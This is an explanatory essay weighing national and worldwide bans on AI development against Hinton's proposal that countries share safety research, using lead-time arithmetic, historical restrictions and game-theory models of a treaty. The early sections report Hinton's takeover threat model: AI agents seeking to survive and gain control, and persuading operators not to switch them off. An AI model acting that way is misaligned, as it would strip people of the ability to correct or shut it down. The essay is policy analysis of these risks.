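# Banning AI Development or Sharing Safety Research Between Countries

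## The argument and the terms it uses

AI researchers and lawmakers disagree about whether countries should stop developing artificial intelligence or continue and try to keep it under control. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gave one of the best-known arguments for continuing in a keynote at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Hinton won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on artificial neural networks, the technology behind almost all of today's AI, and has spent much of his time since leaving Google in 2023 warning about AI. He argued that humanity cannot give up AI because it is too useful and because other countries would continue if one stopped. He proposed that each country develop AI on its own but share what it learns about keeping AI from wanting to take control away from people.

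Hinton fears AI agents, which are systems that act in the world (they book a flight, or write a program and run it) instead of only answering questions. He argued that an agent with a task will try to stay in existence and gain more control, since both help with nearly any task. He also argued that people could not simply switch off an agent much cleverer than they are, because it would talk its operators out of doing so. *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* (Jin and Qian, 2025) quotes his comparison with adults manipulating three-year-olds. In a speech the previous December, he had put the chance that AI leads to human extinction within three decades at 10 to 20 percent. He compared the situation to keeping a cute tiger cub that will grow up able to kill its owner. The owner can either train the cub never to attack or get rid of it, but Hinton said that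 getting rid of AI is impossible.

Hinton named health care, education, climate change and new materials as uses of AI. TMTPost's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Delivers Speech at WAIC in Shanghai* gives the first three as his reasons for saying that nobody can discard the technology. He added that if one country gave up AI, the rest would not follow. Since every government would want to prevent an AI takeover, he called for an international community of AI safety institutes to work on training AI to be benign. Pandaily's *AI ‘Godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025* also reports this proposal. Sixth Tone reported that the Chinese premier Li Qiang announced a separate initiative at the opening ceremony, for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

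One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), a podcast interview from two days earlier, has a fuller version of the case against a ban. Co-host Richard Dearlove, a former head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, suggested a global disarmament treaty modelled on Cold War arms control. Hinton did not think this was possible. He said that nuclear weapons are only good for blowing things up, whereas AI is mostly good, and that AI is also much harder to monitor. He argued that no state could know what another was developing without access to all its servers, and that no state would grant that access because inspectors could then see everything.

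### Six premises

Hinton did not number his steps. Written out, they come to six:

1. If one country bans AI, the others go on developing it.
2. States will not agree to a worldwide ban, or could not check one if they did.
3. The benefits of AI are too great to forgo.
4. All states want to prevent AI from taking over.
5. Making AI benign takes a different technique from making it smart.
6. States can therefore develop AI separately and share the technique for making it benign.

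Premise 1 is an objection to a unilateral ban, which one country adopts whatever others do. It doesn't apply to a worldwide ban, which binds every country able to develop the AI in question. The argument against a worldwide ban therefore rests on premise 2, which contains two claims, either of which could be true without the other. Governments might refuse to sign, or they might sign but lack verification, the means by which one state confirms that another is keeping an agreement. Hinton's remark about servers connects the two claims, because he was predicting that states would refuse inspection because it exposes too much, not that inspection would be technically impossible. A method of checking that exposed less would weaken this part of his case.

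Premise 3 also bears on two separate questions, whether governments will stop AI development and whether people ought to forgo its benefits. On the podcast, Hinton concluded directly from AI's good uses that nobody can stop its development. That is a forecast about governments, and it could come true even if the benefits disappointed, as long as governments kept expecting them. Whether people ought to forgo the benefits depends on what AI delivers. Hinton's account of the benefits is mixed. His niece answers letters for a health service. Each letter used to take her 25 minutes and now takes five with a chatbot, so the service needs a fifth of the staff for the same number of letters. He welcomes such gains in efficiency in medicine, because patients could use five times as much care. Where demand is limited, he expects unemployment.

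Premise 4 rests on a simple rule, that people cooperate when their interests agree. Hinton told Jin and Qian that a country that found a good way to prevent a takeover would be very happy to share it. He gave Zhao a more detailed version that December, reported in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (2025). He said governments have a common interest in preventing a takeover and in not letting AI make new viruses easy to create. Their interests are opposed on cyberattacks, fake videos and autonomous weapons, so he expects no cooperation at all on those. He did not expect the United States to join in while Donald Trump is in power. He thought European countries, Singapore and South Korea might begin, perhaps with China as a very important partner, and the United States could join later. This is a large concession, because many of the strongest models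 come from American companies, and it means a country can have the interest premise 4 describes and still not cooperate.

### How developers build a frontier model

Premise 5 is about how developers make AI, especially frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. As Hinton explained on One Decision, programmers write code for learning, and the model then derives its knowledge from data, so its makers have something like a parent's control over a child. They do not write the rules that the model follows. Making a model requires data (text, images, sound and program code), algorithms (the network's design and learning procedure) and compute (the computing work). Engineers count compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication.

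Training begins with a network whose connection strengths, known as parameters or weights, are random numbers. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have made the correct token more probable, and adjusts all the weights a little accordingly. It repeats this across trillions of tokens. As Hinton pointed out to Zhao, a model cannot reliably predict the first word of an answer without understanding the question.

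The compute needed grows with the size of the network and with the amount of text. A common approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For each token, the prediction costs about two operations per parameter and the corrections about four. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text therefore takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, FLOP. One chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 475 years for this; 10,000 of them would need two and a half weeks. That is why developers build large data centres, and why some proposals for limiting AI start from chips and the size of training runs.

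A model that has only been through this stage can continue a threat as fluently as a recipe. Hinton complains that developers train on everything they can find, including the diaries of serial killers, and he wants them to choose the data more strictly. Developers shape most of the model's behaviour afterwards, through further training. They show it examples of good answers. Then people or other models grade its attempts, and the training adjusts the weights to make highly graded answers more likely. This second method, reinforcement learning, also makes models better at mathematics and programming by rewarding correct results. The same method can therefore change both a model's behaviour and its abilities, which is a first reason to treat premise 5 with care.

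The finished product is a file of weights. Some developers publish this file, making an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. Others keep the file secret and sell access to the model, but a competitor can still use its answers for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Hinton thought the Chinese company DeepSeek had probably built its models this way. Open weights and distillation can both shorten a developer's lead, which is the time a follower needs, at its present pace, to match what the leader can do today.

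Safety research is work on keeping AI benign by giving it acceptable aims, testing it for dangerous behaviour and keeping it correctable. Capability research makes AI better at tasks, whatever its aims. In Malay Mail's *‘Like a car with no steering wheel’* (2026), Hinton guesses that "maybe one percent" of work on AI goes into making it safer; he had earlier suggested that keeping AI in line with human intentions should get at least a third of computing resources. He is mainly interested in AI's aims. He has no faith in off switches, and he thinks the usual talk of aligning AI with human values is confused, because people's values conflict. He would like AI to care about people as a mother cares for her baby, the only case he knows in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) points out that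 researchers have no reliable method for ensuring anything like this, so the technique Hinton most wants states to share has not yet been found.

At the Shanghai conference, Hinton was cautious about whether techniques for making AI kind could be separate from those that make it smart. He suggested to Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, that AI be trained separately for intelligence and for kindness. He then said that this possibility deserved serious research but "may not be true", according to zhangxinyue (2025) in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Multimodal Chatbots Are Already Conscious in Shanghai*. He said methods that work on today's systems might fail on more intelligent ones, much as Newton's laws fail near the speed of light. By December he sounded more confident, telling Zhao that the two problems were "more or less independent".

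If a method can fail at the next level of intelligence, as the comparison with Newton suggests, researchers have to keep testing it on the smartest systems, which companies and states guard most closely. Hinton's December plan addresses this problem, at least on paper. Each country would have a research institute with access to that country's smartest AI. The institute would find out which techniques work on that AI and share them without revealing how the AI itself works. Some countries already have an AI safety institute, a government body that tests AI models and studies their risks, which could take on this role.

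### What a ban could cover

People who argue about "a ban on AI" often have different bans in mind. The widest would cover all AI, including software that reads X-rays or filters spam. A ban on new data centres would leave existing systems running but limit the compute available for new ones. A limit on training size would outlaw training runs above some number of FLOP and leave smaller models legal. The narrowest ban would cover only superintelligence, AI that is much more capable than humans at essentially all intellectual tasks. Because this ban depends on what a system can do, lawmakers would need a way to tell whether a system qualifies, preferably before it is built.

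Two bills from 2026 combine different scopes. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes the UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, a private member's bill that the MP Alex Sobel introduced in September. It defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can displace, circumvent or subvert the human authorities. It would also have the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs that could go into building such a system. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar proposed an Artificial Superintelligence Ban Act, which would ban superintelligence and impose a moratorium on AI development more generally until the country has safety regulations.

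Any of these prohibitions can bind one state, a coalition or the whole world, and a campaign may aim at more than one of these levels. Both bills would bind a single country while seeking international agreement. Andrea Miotti, whose non-profit ControlAI drafted the British bill, wants governments to prohibit superintelligence worldwide and leave other AI alone. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti argues that countries need other AI for defence, science and their economies.

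In July 2025 Hinton clearly rejected a ban on all AI, whether by one country or the whole world. He reasoned that if one country stopped, the others would continue, and that the world as a whole will not give up AI because of its good uses, and could not check that everyone had. He did not discuss bans by coalitions, but premise 1 applies to them to the extent that capable countries stay outside. He also did not discuss bans on building data centres or limits on training, and his reasons only partly apply to these. Under either rule, existing models would continue to help doctors and teachers, so fewer benefits would be lost. His point about servers applies to a training limit, because an outsider cannot tell the size of a training run by looking at the building, but it applies less to a ban on building data centres.

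A ban on superintelligence alone is harder to judge. Hinton seemed to rule it out along with other bans on One Decision, where he saw no chance of stopping AI and called a benevolent superintelligence the only hope. But the benefits he listed there were better health care, better education and more efficient industries, and he gave no reason to think that these require a machine that outdoes people at everything. He has since come to favour prohibiting the development of superintelligence, according to *«Крестный отец» ИИ считает его способным уничтожить человечество*, the Russian newspaper Kommersant's account of his interview with The Times.

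## What happens if one country stops

If the United States banned the development of frontier models, Chinese companies such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba would keep their engineers, chips and customers, and no American law could make them stop. This is the core of premise 1, and campaigners for a worldwide ban accept it too. They disagree among themselves about how much time one country's ban would gain and whether a country might have other reasons to stop alone.

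Some of the work would also move abroad. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, an essay for the non-profit ControlAI, Leahy and Alfour expect American companies that cannot build data centres at home to build them in places such as the United Arab Emirates. They add that several employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have already joined Chinese technology companies or co-founded start-ups in China.

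So far these departures are exceptions. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian cites research finding that 87% of the Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019 were still at US institutions in 2025. Qian attributes this to American labs offering plenty of compute, early access to new results and roughly eight times the pay of Chinese labs. A ban on frontier work would remove most of these attractions, so the 87% figure is weak evidence of where the same people would go after one. However, Chinese labs are short of chips and could not give many newcomers the compute to run experiments.

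If one country stops developing AI, its users can switch to foreign models or to open-weight models they already have. In August 2026, seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, were Chinese open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. No government can recall a model once people all over the world have copied it. The largest models are hard to run, though. Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and one recommended set-up has at least 64 specialised chips. Most people therefore need a company to run such a model for them, and a government can regulate companies on its own territory.

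### How long the frontier would stand still

Suppose the leading country stops for P months, and its lead is L months. The followers then advance at a fraction k of their earlier pace. They need L/k months to reach the point at which the leader stopped, and until then the best AI in the world gets no better, unless the leader starts again first. So

standstill = the smaller of P and L/k

If the leading country is six months ahead and its followers keep up their pace (k = 1), a three-month ban in the leading country stops the frontier from advancing for three months. A two-year or permanent ban stops it for only six months. If the followers slow to half their pace (k = 0.5), a long ban stops it for 12 months. No ban, of any length, in a country behind the leader stops the frontier, because that country isn't at the frontier. The followers could also speed up (k > 1) if the leader's researchers,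 customers and unsold chips went to them. At k = 1.5, a long ban by the leader would stop the frontier for only four months.

The standstill can understate the effect of a permanent ban. Suppose the leader and followers used to improve equally fast, and the followers stay at half pace even after they pass the old frontier. Two years into the ban, the world then has the AI it would otherwise have had after six months, a delay of 18 months that is still growing. With k = 1, the delay stays at six months permanently.

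Slowing down gains no more time than stopping does. If a leader with a six-month lead continues at half speed and k = 1, it loses its lead after a year. By then the frontier has advanced by six months' worth of progress instead of 12, so the gain is six months, the same as from stopping, but spread over a longer period.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) reach the same figure in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which proposes a draft treaty for a worldwide halt. They estimate that an American pause alone "might buy around six months" before the nearest Chinese company catches up, which in the terms used here is a lead of six months with k = 1. They think a halt by the United States and China together, with no enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years.

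### How far behind Chinese developers are

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of ability. By this index, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026. DeepSeek had presented the model as roughly equal to current American models. The Decoder reports that CAISI placed it level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, and concluded that the gap with American models was widening.

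The most recent figure is much smaller. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found, for each open-weight model, the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had matched its score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so a single reading depends a good deal on its date. Raschka compared open models with proprietary ones, not Chinese models with American ones. The leading open model is Chinese and the leading proprietary model is American, but a stronger Chinese model with secret weights would make the national gap smaller still.

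The choice of tests explains part of the disagreement. In *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, open models trailed by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train for a public test, on purpose or by accident, which inflates the scores of whichever side does it more.

The American lead also varies by skill. In July 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, tested how well Kimi K3 could turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. It scored 32.2 percent, against 76.2 percent for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, however, Kimi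 K3 completed all 32 steps in one attempt out of ten. If a ban is meant to delay dangerous hacking ability, the general indices probably understate the American lead.

Stanford's AI Index found an even smaller-looking gap, with the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in the spring of 2026, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). This is a difference in scores, which must be converted into time before it can be used in the formula. Near the top of a test, a small difference in score can take many months to close.

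| Measure | Lead in months (L) | Longest standstill, k = 1 | Longest standstill, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2026 | 8 | 8 | 16 |

The figures in the table have two weaknesses. They cover only released models, and developers on both sides have better ones in-house. They also measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability, whereas L is how long the follower would take, at its own pace, to reach the leader's present ability. These times are equal only if both sides improve equally fast. Mozilla, an advocate of open models, estimated in September 2026 that open models were 4.4 months behind in the length of task they could handle, and that this length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, 4.4 months of progress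 by closed models is 0.8 of a doubling, which open models would cover in about three months.

The size of a country's lead limits how much it can slow AI development for safety without falling behind. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for developers to slow the growth of AI's abilities without halting it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he estimates that spending an extra year or two on making models safe could greatly reduce the danger. In another passage, quoted by Qian, he warns that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. To gain a full year from an eight-month lead, the followers would have to slow to two thirds of their pace, or to a quarter if the lead were three months. Amodei's plan therefore ends with coordination with other governments, including China's.

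The size of the lead may matter less in politics than these calculations suggest. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that after Kimi K3 appeared, the White House adviser David Sacks argued that the United States could not risk slowing AI down with excessive regulation. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. If no lead would be large enough, measuring it more exactly will not settle whether to slow down.

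### What could slow the followers

Followers save effort by learning from the leader. American companies publish papers that show which methods work, and Chinese developers train their own models on the outputs of American ones, which is called distillation. If the leader stops, it produces no new papers and no better models to copy. This is the main reason to expect k to fall below 1.

The timing weakens this point. When a ban begins, the leader's research is already published and its existing models may still be on sale, so followers could keep distilling those models until they caught up. They would miss the leader's help mostly after that, when they had to find their own way, and by then the standstill would be over. A ban that also cut off foreign access to existing models would slow followers sooner.

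Nobody has measured how much of Chinese progress comes from distillation. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged that copying from Claude clearly explained part of that model's improvement, but nowhere near all of it. He attributed much of the improvement to the model's size, since it was the largest open model yet. American companies have since made distillation harder. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes new defences at Anthropic and reports that DeepSeek is struggling with companies' practice of hiding a model's reasoning from users.

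The United States can also reduce k directly, by controlling exports of the advanced chips its companies design. Chinese developers had got around these controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, but the US Department of Commerce has since made this harder by tightening its rules on how data centres lend computing capacity to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu has allegedly postponed releases for lack of chips, and that the American lead could grow to nine months if the obstacles to distillation also hold Chinese developers back.

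Chip controls may become somewhat less effective over time. DeepSeek is trying to move its work to Huawei chips, and the more Chinese developers make that switch, the less any American rule can slow them.

A ban at home would also make export controls harder to maintain. American developers are among the largest buyers of advanced chips. If they stopped buying, chipmakers would have a strong incentive to lobby for permission to sell abroad, and k could rise above 1 if the government agreed.

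*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, raises a different objection, that Amodei wants the United States to slow down and widen its lead over China at the same time. It draws on a mathematical model of a two-country race, built by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to overtake it. According to the column, the follower in this model stops sprinting if it comes to see losing control of AI as more damaging, but not if its chip supply is cut. Chip controls could still gain time without changing the follower's mind, because this result concerns what the follower wants to do, whereas k concerns what it can do.

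### Two national restrictions and their effects

No country has stopped frontier development, but economists have studied what happened when governments restricted the use of AI or the funding of another science. On 1 April 2023 the Italian data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks over privacy concerns. Italians could still use competing chatbots and GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology.

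Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) published a first analysis, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, within three weeks. They followed about 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared the change in Italy with the change in Austria and France. Their main result was a fall in output of around 50 percent, but this applied only to releases of finished software by users who listed an employer or other organisation, and only in the first two working days.

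A year later, the same economists replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which used data on more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and covered four working days on either side of the ban. They found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, although Italian programmers closed fewer reported problems. Less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT. In the first two working days they were about 10 percent more likely to produce something, and project owners accepted more of their changes. A plausible reason is that the ChatGPT of early 2023 gave beginners faulty code, which they had to find and fix. Current models program far better, so losing them would probably reduce productivity more.

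*Beyond Code* (2025), a separate study of the Italian block, estimates that productivity fell by 8.7 percent immediately afterwards. The true loss may have been larger, because some of the Italians in the data were still using ChatGPT.

Many Italians evidently looked for ways around the block. A virtual private network, or VPN, can make a user appear to be in another country. The 2023 paper estimates that Google searches about VPNs in Italy were 52 percentage points higher on Google's normalised scale on the first working day of the ban than they would otherwise have been, and averaged 21 points higher over the week. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that disguises where its users are, rose by 9 to 10 percent. Many employers forbid such tools on their machines, so the block was harder to evade at work than at home. These figures concern a finished product, which anyone can reach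 from a laptop. A ban on development would be much harder to evade inside the country, because a company cannot hide a frontier training run behind a VPN.

Biology offers a closer parallel to a limit on research. In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still use private and state money. In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), the economists Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern used citations to earlier papers to track later research in the United States and abroad. After the restriction, American research in the field was 35 to 40 percent below the level they would have expected. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. Scientists at elite American universities and Americans who worked with foreign partners then led a recovery.

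So even a mild restriction held back a leading country's research for about two years. The recovery partly supports Hinton, because foreign partnerships were one way American scientists got round the rule. An outright ban on AI development would be harder to get round at home, since no private donor could legally fund the work. It would also give researchers a stronger reason to take their knowledge abroad.

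### Reasons to stop alone

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium on new AI data centres in the United States until safeguards are in place. This would slow American developers but not stop them, because they could keep training in their existing data centres and put more money into better algorithms. Leahy and Alfour illustrate what better algorithms can do with OpenAI's GPT-2, a 2019 language model that may have cost about $43,000 to train. An equivalent model now costs about $73. The local ballot measures on data centres in November 2026 raise the same problem on a smaller scale, because a developer that one community turns away can look for a site in another.

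Leahy and Alfour oppose the national moratorium on new data centres, which they call "unilateral disarmament". They argue that data centres serve the armed forces, science and the wider economy, so a country that stopped building them would weaken itself and could only hope that its rivals would follow. Yet they think it would be good for a country to ban superintelligence on its own, because they regard superintelligence as uncontrollable and think it could seize power from the government of the country that built it. In their view, such a ban would protect the country without giving its rivals an advantage.

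The argument depends on superintelligence being uncontrollable. If a state could control one, forgoing it while a rival built one would be disarmament on a far larger scale than a halt to construction. Someone unsure whether control is possible has to weigh the risk of losing it at home against the risk of facing a rival who kept it. Hinton's own analogy favours Leahy and Alfour here, because a tiger that nobody has learned to train is no asset to its owner.

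Premise 1 also does not imply that stopping alone is useless. Suppose, for illustration, that an American and a Chinese project each carried an independent 10 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 19 percent with both running and 10 percent if the American project stopped. The remaining project might become more careful without a close competitor, which would lower its risk, or it might hire the departing researchers and go faster, which would raise it. Leahy and Alfour want a prohibition that binds everyone, and do not claim that a national ban is enough. They point out that Alibaba openly aims at superintelligence.

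Supporters of acting first also hope that others will follow the example. A commitment in Amodei's essay provides a small test of this. Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, with access like that of employees, without waiting for competitors to do the same. The New Indian Express column reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's plan within 48 hours. However, endorsing a plan is easy, and letting in evaluators is a far smaller sacrifice than halting development, which a country that gave up its lead would be asking its rivals to do.

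A single country can also have bargaining power. OpenAI responded to the Italian authority's concerns within a month, and Italy then lifted its block. Although Italy is only a medium-sized market, it had bargaining power because it could offer to restore access to its users. A state that stops development permanently, whatever others do, has no such offer to make. Leahy and Alfour therefore recommend agreements whose limits take effect only once a critical mass of countries has joined, so that each country can commit in advance without having to stop alone.

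## Whether states would agree to a worldwide ban

A country can be worse off if it alone stops developing AI, even when it would be better off if its rivals stopped too. Hinton argues that governments would refuse a worldwide ban. Whether he is right depends on how they weigh the gain from getting ahead against the danger, and on whether each believes the others would actually stop.

### A game with two states

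*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, models two equally capable states that can each either continue developing ever stronger AI or stop. In this model, p is the chance that continuing ends in a catastrophe for both, C is the harm that catastrophe would do to each state, and W is the gain from getting ahead, which is also the other state's loss.

If both states stop, each scores 0. If only one continues, it scores (1 − p)W − pC on average. The state that stopped scores −(1 − p)W − pC, because it falls behind if there is no catastrophe and shares in the catastrophe if there is one. If both continue, each has an even chance of getting ahead, so the gains and losses from the race cancel out on average and each scores −pC. The table gives one state's scores when W is 10 and C is 90.

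| Choices | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 | 0 |
| This state continues, its rival stops | 5 | −10 |
| Both continue | −4.5 | −18 |
| This state stops, its rival continues | −14 | −26 |

At 5 percent, each state does better by continuing, whatever its rival does. It scores 5 rather than 0 if the rival stops, and −4.5 rather than −14 if the rival continues. Both states therefore continue and score −4.5, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty would need penalties to survive in this case, because each side gains by breaking it.

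At 20 percent, a state does better to stop if its rival has stopped (0 against −10) and to continue if its rival continues (−18 against −26). The outcome is therefore stable whether both stop or both continue. This is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the others.

The game changes from one kind to the other when the probability of catastrophe, p, equals W/(W + C), where W is the benefit of getting ahead and C is the harm from a catastrophe. This threshold is 10 percent if leaders think a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as getting ahead would be good, and 1 percent if they think it would be 99 times as bad. Hinton estimates the risk of extinction at 10 to 20 percent, which is at or above the first threshold. Leaders who shared his estimate would mostly want a worldwide ban, provided they could trust it.

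In this game, a state should stop if it thinks the chance of its rival stopping is above (1 − p)W/(pC). This threshold is 90 percent when p is 11 percent, 44 percent when p is 20 percent, and 11 percent when p is 50 percent, so more frightened leaders need less proof that their rival will stop.

Leaders may also fear defeat far more than they value victory. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a warning, based on the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were lagging behind a rival. If they think falling behind is as bad as the catastrophe, the loss assigned to it rises from 10 to 90. At p = 20 percent the game is still a stag hunt, because a state can't fall behind a rival that has stopped. But the confidence a state needs that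 its rival will stop, before it stops too, rises from 44 to 80 percent.

In the table, the danger is the same whether one state continues or both do. If each project instead carried its own independent 20 percent risk, the combined risk from two would be 36 percent. A state whose rival continued would then score −32.4 by continuing too and −26 by stopping, so stopping would be best whatever the rival did.

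*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents the model behind the newspaper column on Amodei's plan and puts the risk from racing at 15 percent. The model can be applied to two equal states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about who would win. Racing is then the only stable outcome if the catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each state pauses even if the other races. Between those values, the outcome depends on trust. A pause in this model is temporary, and one of the two states still reaches a safe superintelligence afterwards, so the result supports a moratorium better than a permanent ban.

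Restraint is harder when AI makes money before the final breakthrough. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, modelled a choice between normal and accelerated development and found the same two kinds of game. When states chose repeatedly, cooperation was easier to sustain if acceleration brought little extra income before the breakthrough, but AI already earns a great deal of money. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is even more pessimistic. In its model, competitors may deploy a system as fast as they can even though they expect to end up worse off, and verification slows the race at first but makes its last stage less stable.

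### The case against a treaty

Opponents of a treaty doubt that governments will ever be able to trust each other. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a study for the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, Thierer (2023) calls bans and pauses futile because many nations would never give up capabilities that their adversaries are developing. It is true in both columns of the table that a state does better to continue if its rival does, but this does not show what the state would do under a treaty that also stopped the rival.

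McBride and Thierer (2025) argue in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that states sign such treaties and then cheat when their security or prosperity is at stake, and that AI safety agreements will never bind illiberal governments. New limits would therefore hold back the United States while others caught up. They point out that China declined to sign even a non-binding document on military AI. They also say that treaties on nuclear and similar weapons had a clear aim and covered components that were scarce, expensive or hard to move.

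McBride and Thierer also object that people cannot agree on what "safe" or "aligned" AI means, even within one country. This is an argument against treaties that prescribe values for AI. A ban on superintelligence would only require states to agree on what nobody may build, though that is also hard to define.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reproduces a more troubling objection, made in 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He argued that a government that takes AI seriously enough to fear it will also realise that military and economic dominance is at stake, and that being a few months behind could mean being behind permanently. In the game, the same evidence would raise p and W together, so more alarming AI would not necessarily make a treaty easier to agree. With p at 20 percent and C at 90, the stag hunt turns back into a prisoner's dilemma once W exceeds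 22.5.

The same essay answers another critic, Hunter Ash, who argues that nuclear deterrence works because states can build bombs without using them. He says that building a superintelligence would be the same act as using it, so a state that kept to an agreement would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that an agreement makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is well above 50 percent. But the threshold is lower than 50 percent if a catastrophe would do more harm than getting ahead would do good. Ash is right that misplaced trust would be very damaging, which is a reason to demand good verification.

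### The case for a treaty

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think states would sign a ban if they understood the threat. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they say that people who expect cheating are imagining a 95 percent chance of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance that everyone dies. They admit that some state might gamble at those odds, shown in the first column of the table, but they think the real odds are far worse because nobody is close to being able to control a superintelligence. In their view, leaders who expected themselves and their children to die would keep the treaty sincerely and help enforce it.

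The game supports this reasoning. At p = 95 percent, a state needs less than 1 percent confidence that its rival will stop. But few leaders believe p is anywhere near that high, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not rely on every state believing it. They would have the signatories use force, as a last resort, against a state that continued AI development.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from premises that supporters of racing already accept. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a state about to lose the race has a reason to attack before its rival builds it. Racing therefore adds the risk of a war between great powers to the risk of losing control, and both belong in pC. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They also expect many policymakers to dismiss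 superintelligence as science fiction, which would make such a war less likely but also remove the motive for a treaty.

The evidence on what leaders believe is mixed. In September 2026 Donald Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In a speech, Xi Jinping has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI. Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger, citing the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the safety institutes that followed. But these steps required little sacrifice, and most of them came before Trump returned to office.

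The public is more supportive of a ban than governments are. In October 2025, three months after his Shanghai speech, Hinton signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports building it. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that published the statement, 64 percent of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is proven safe and controllable.

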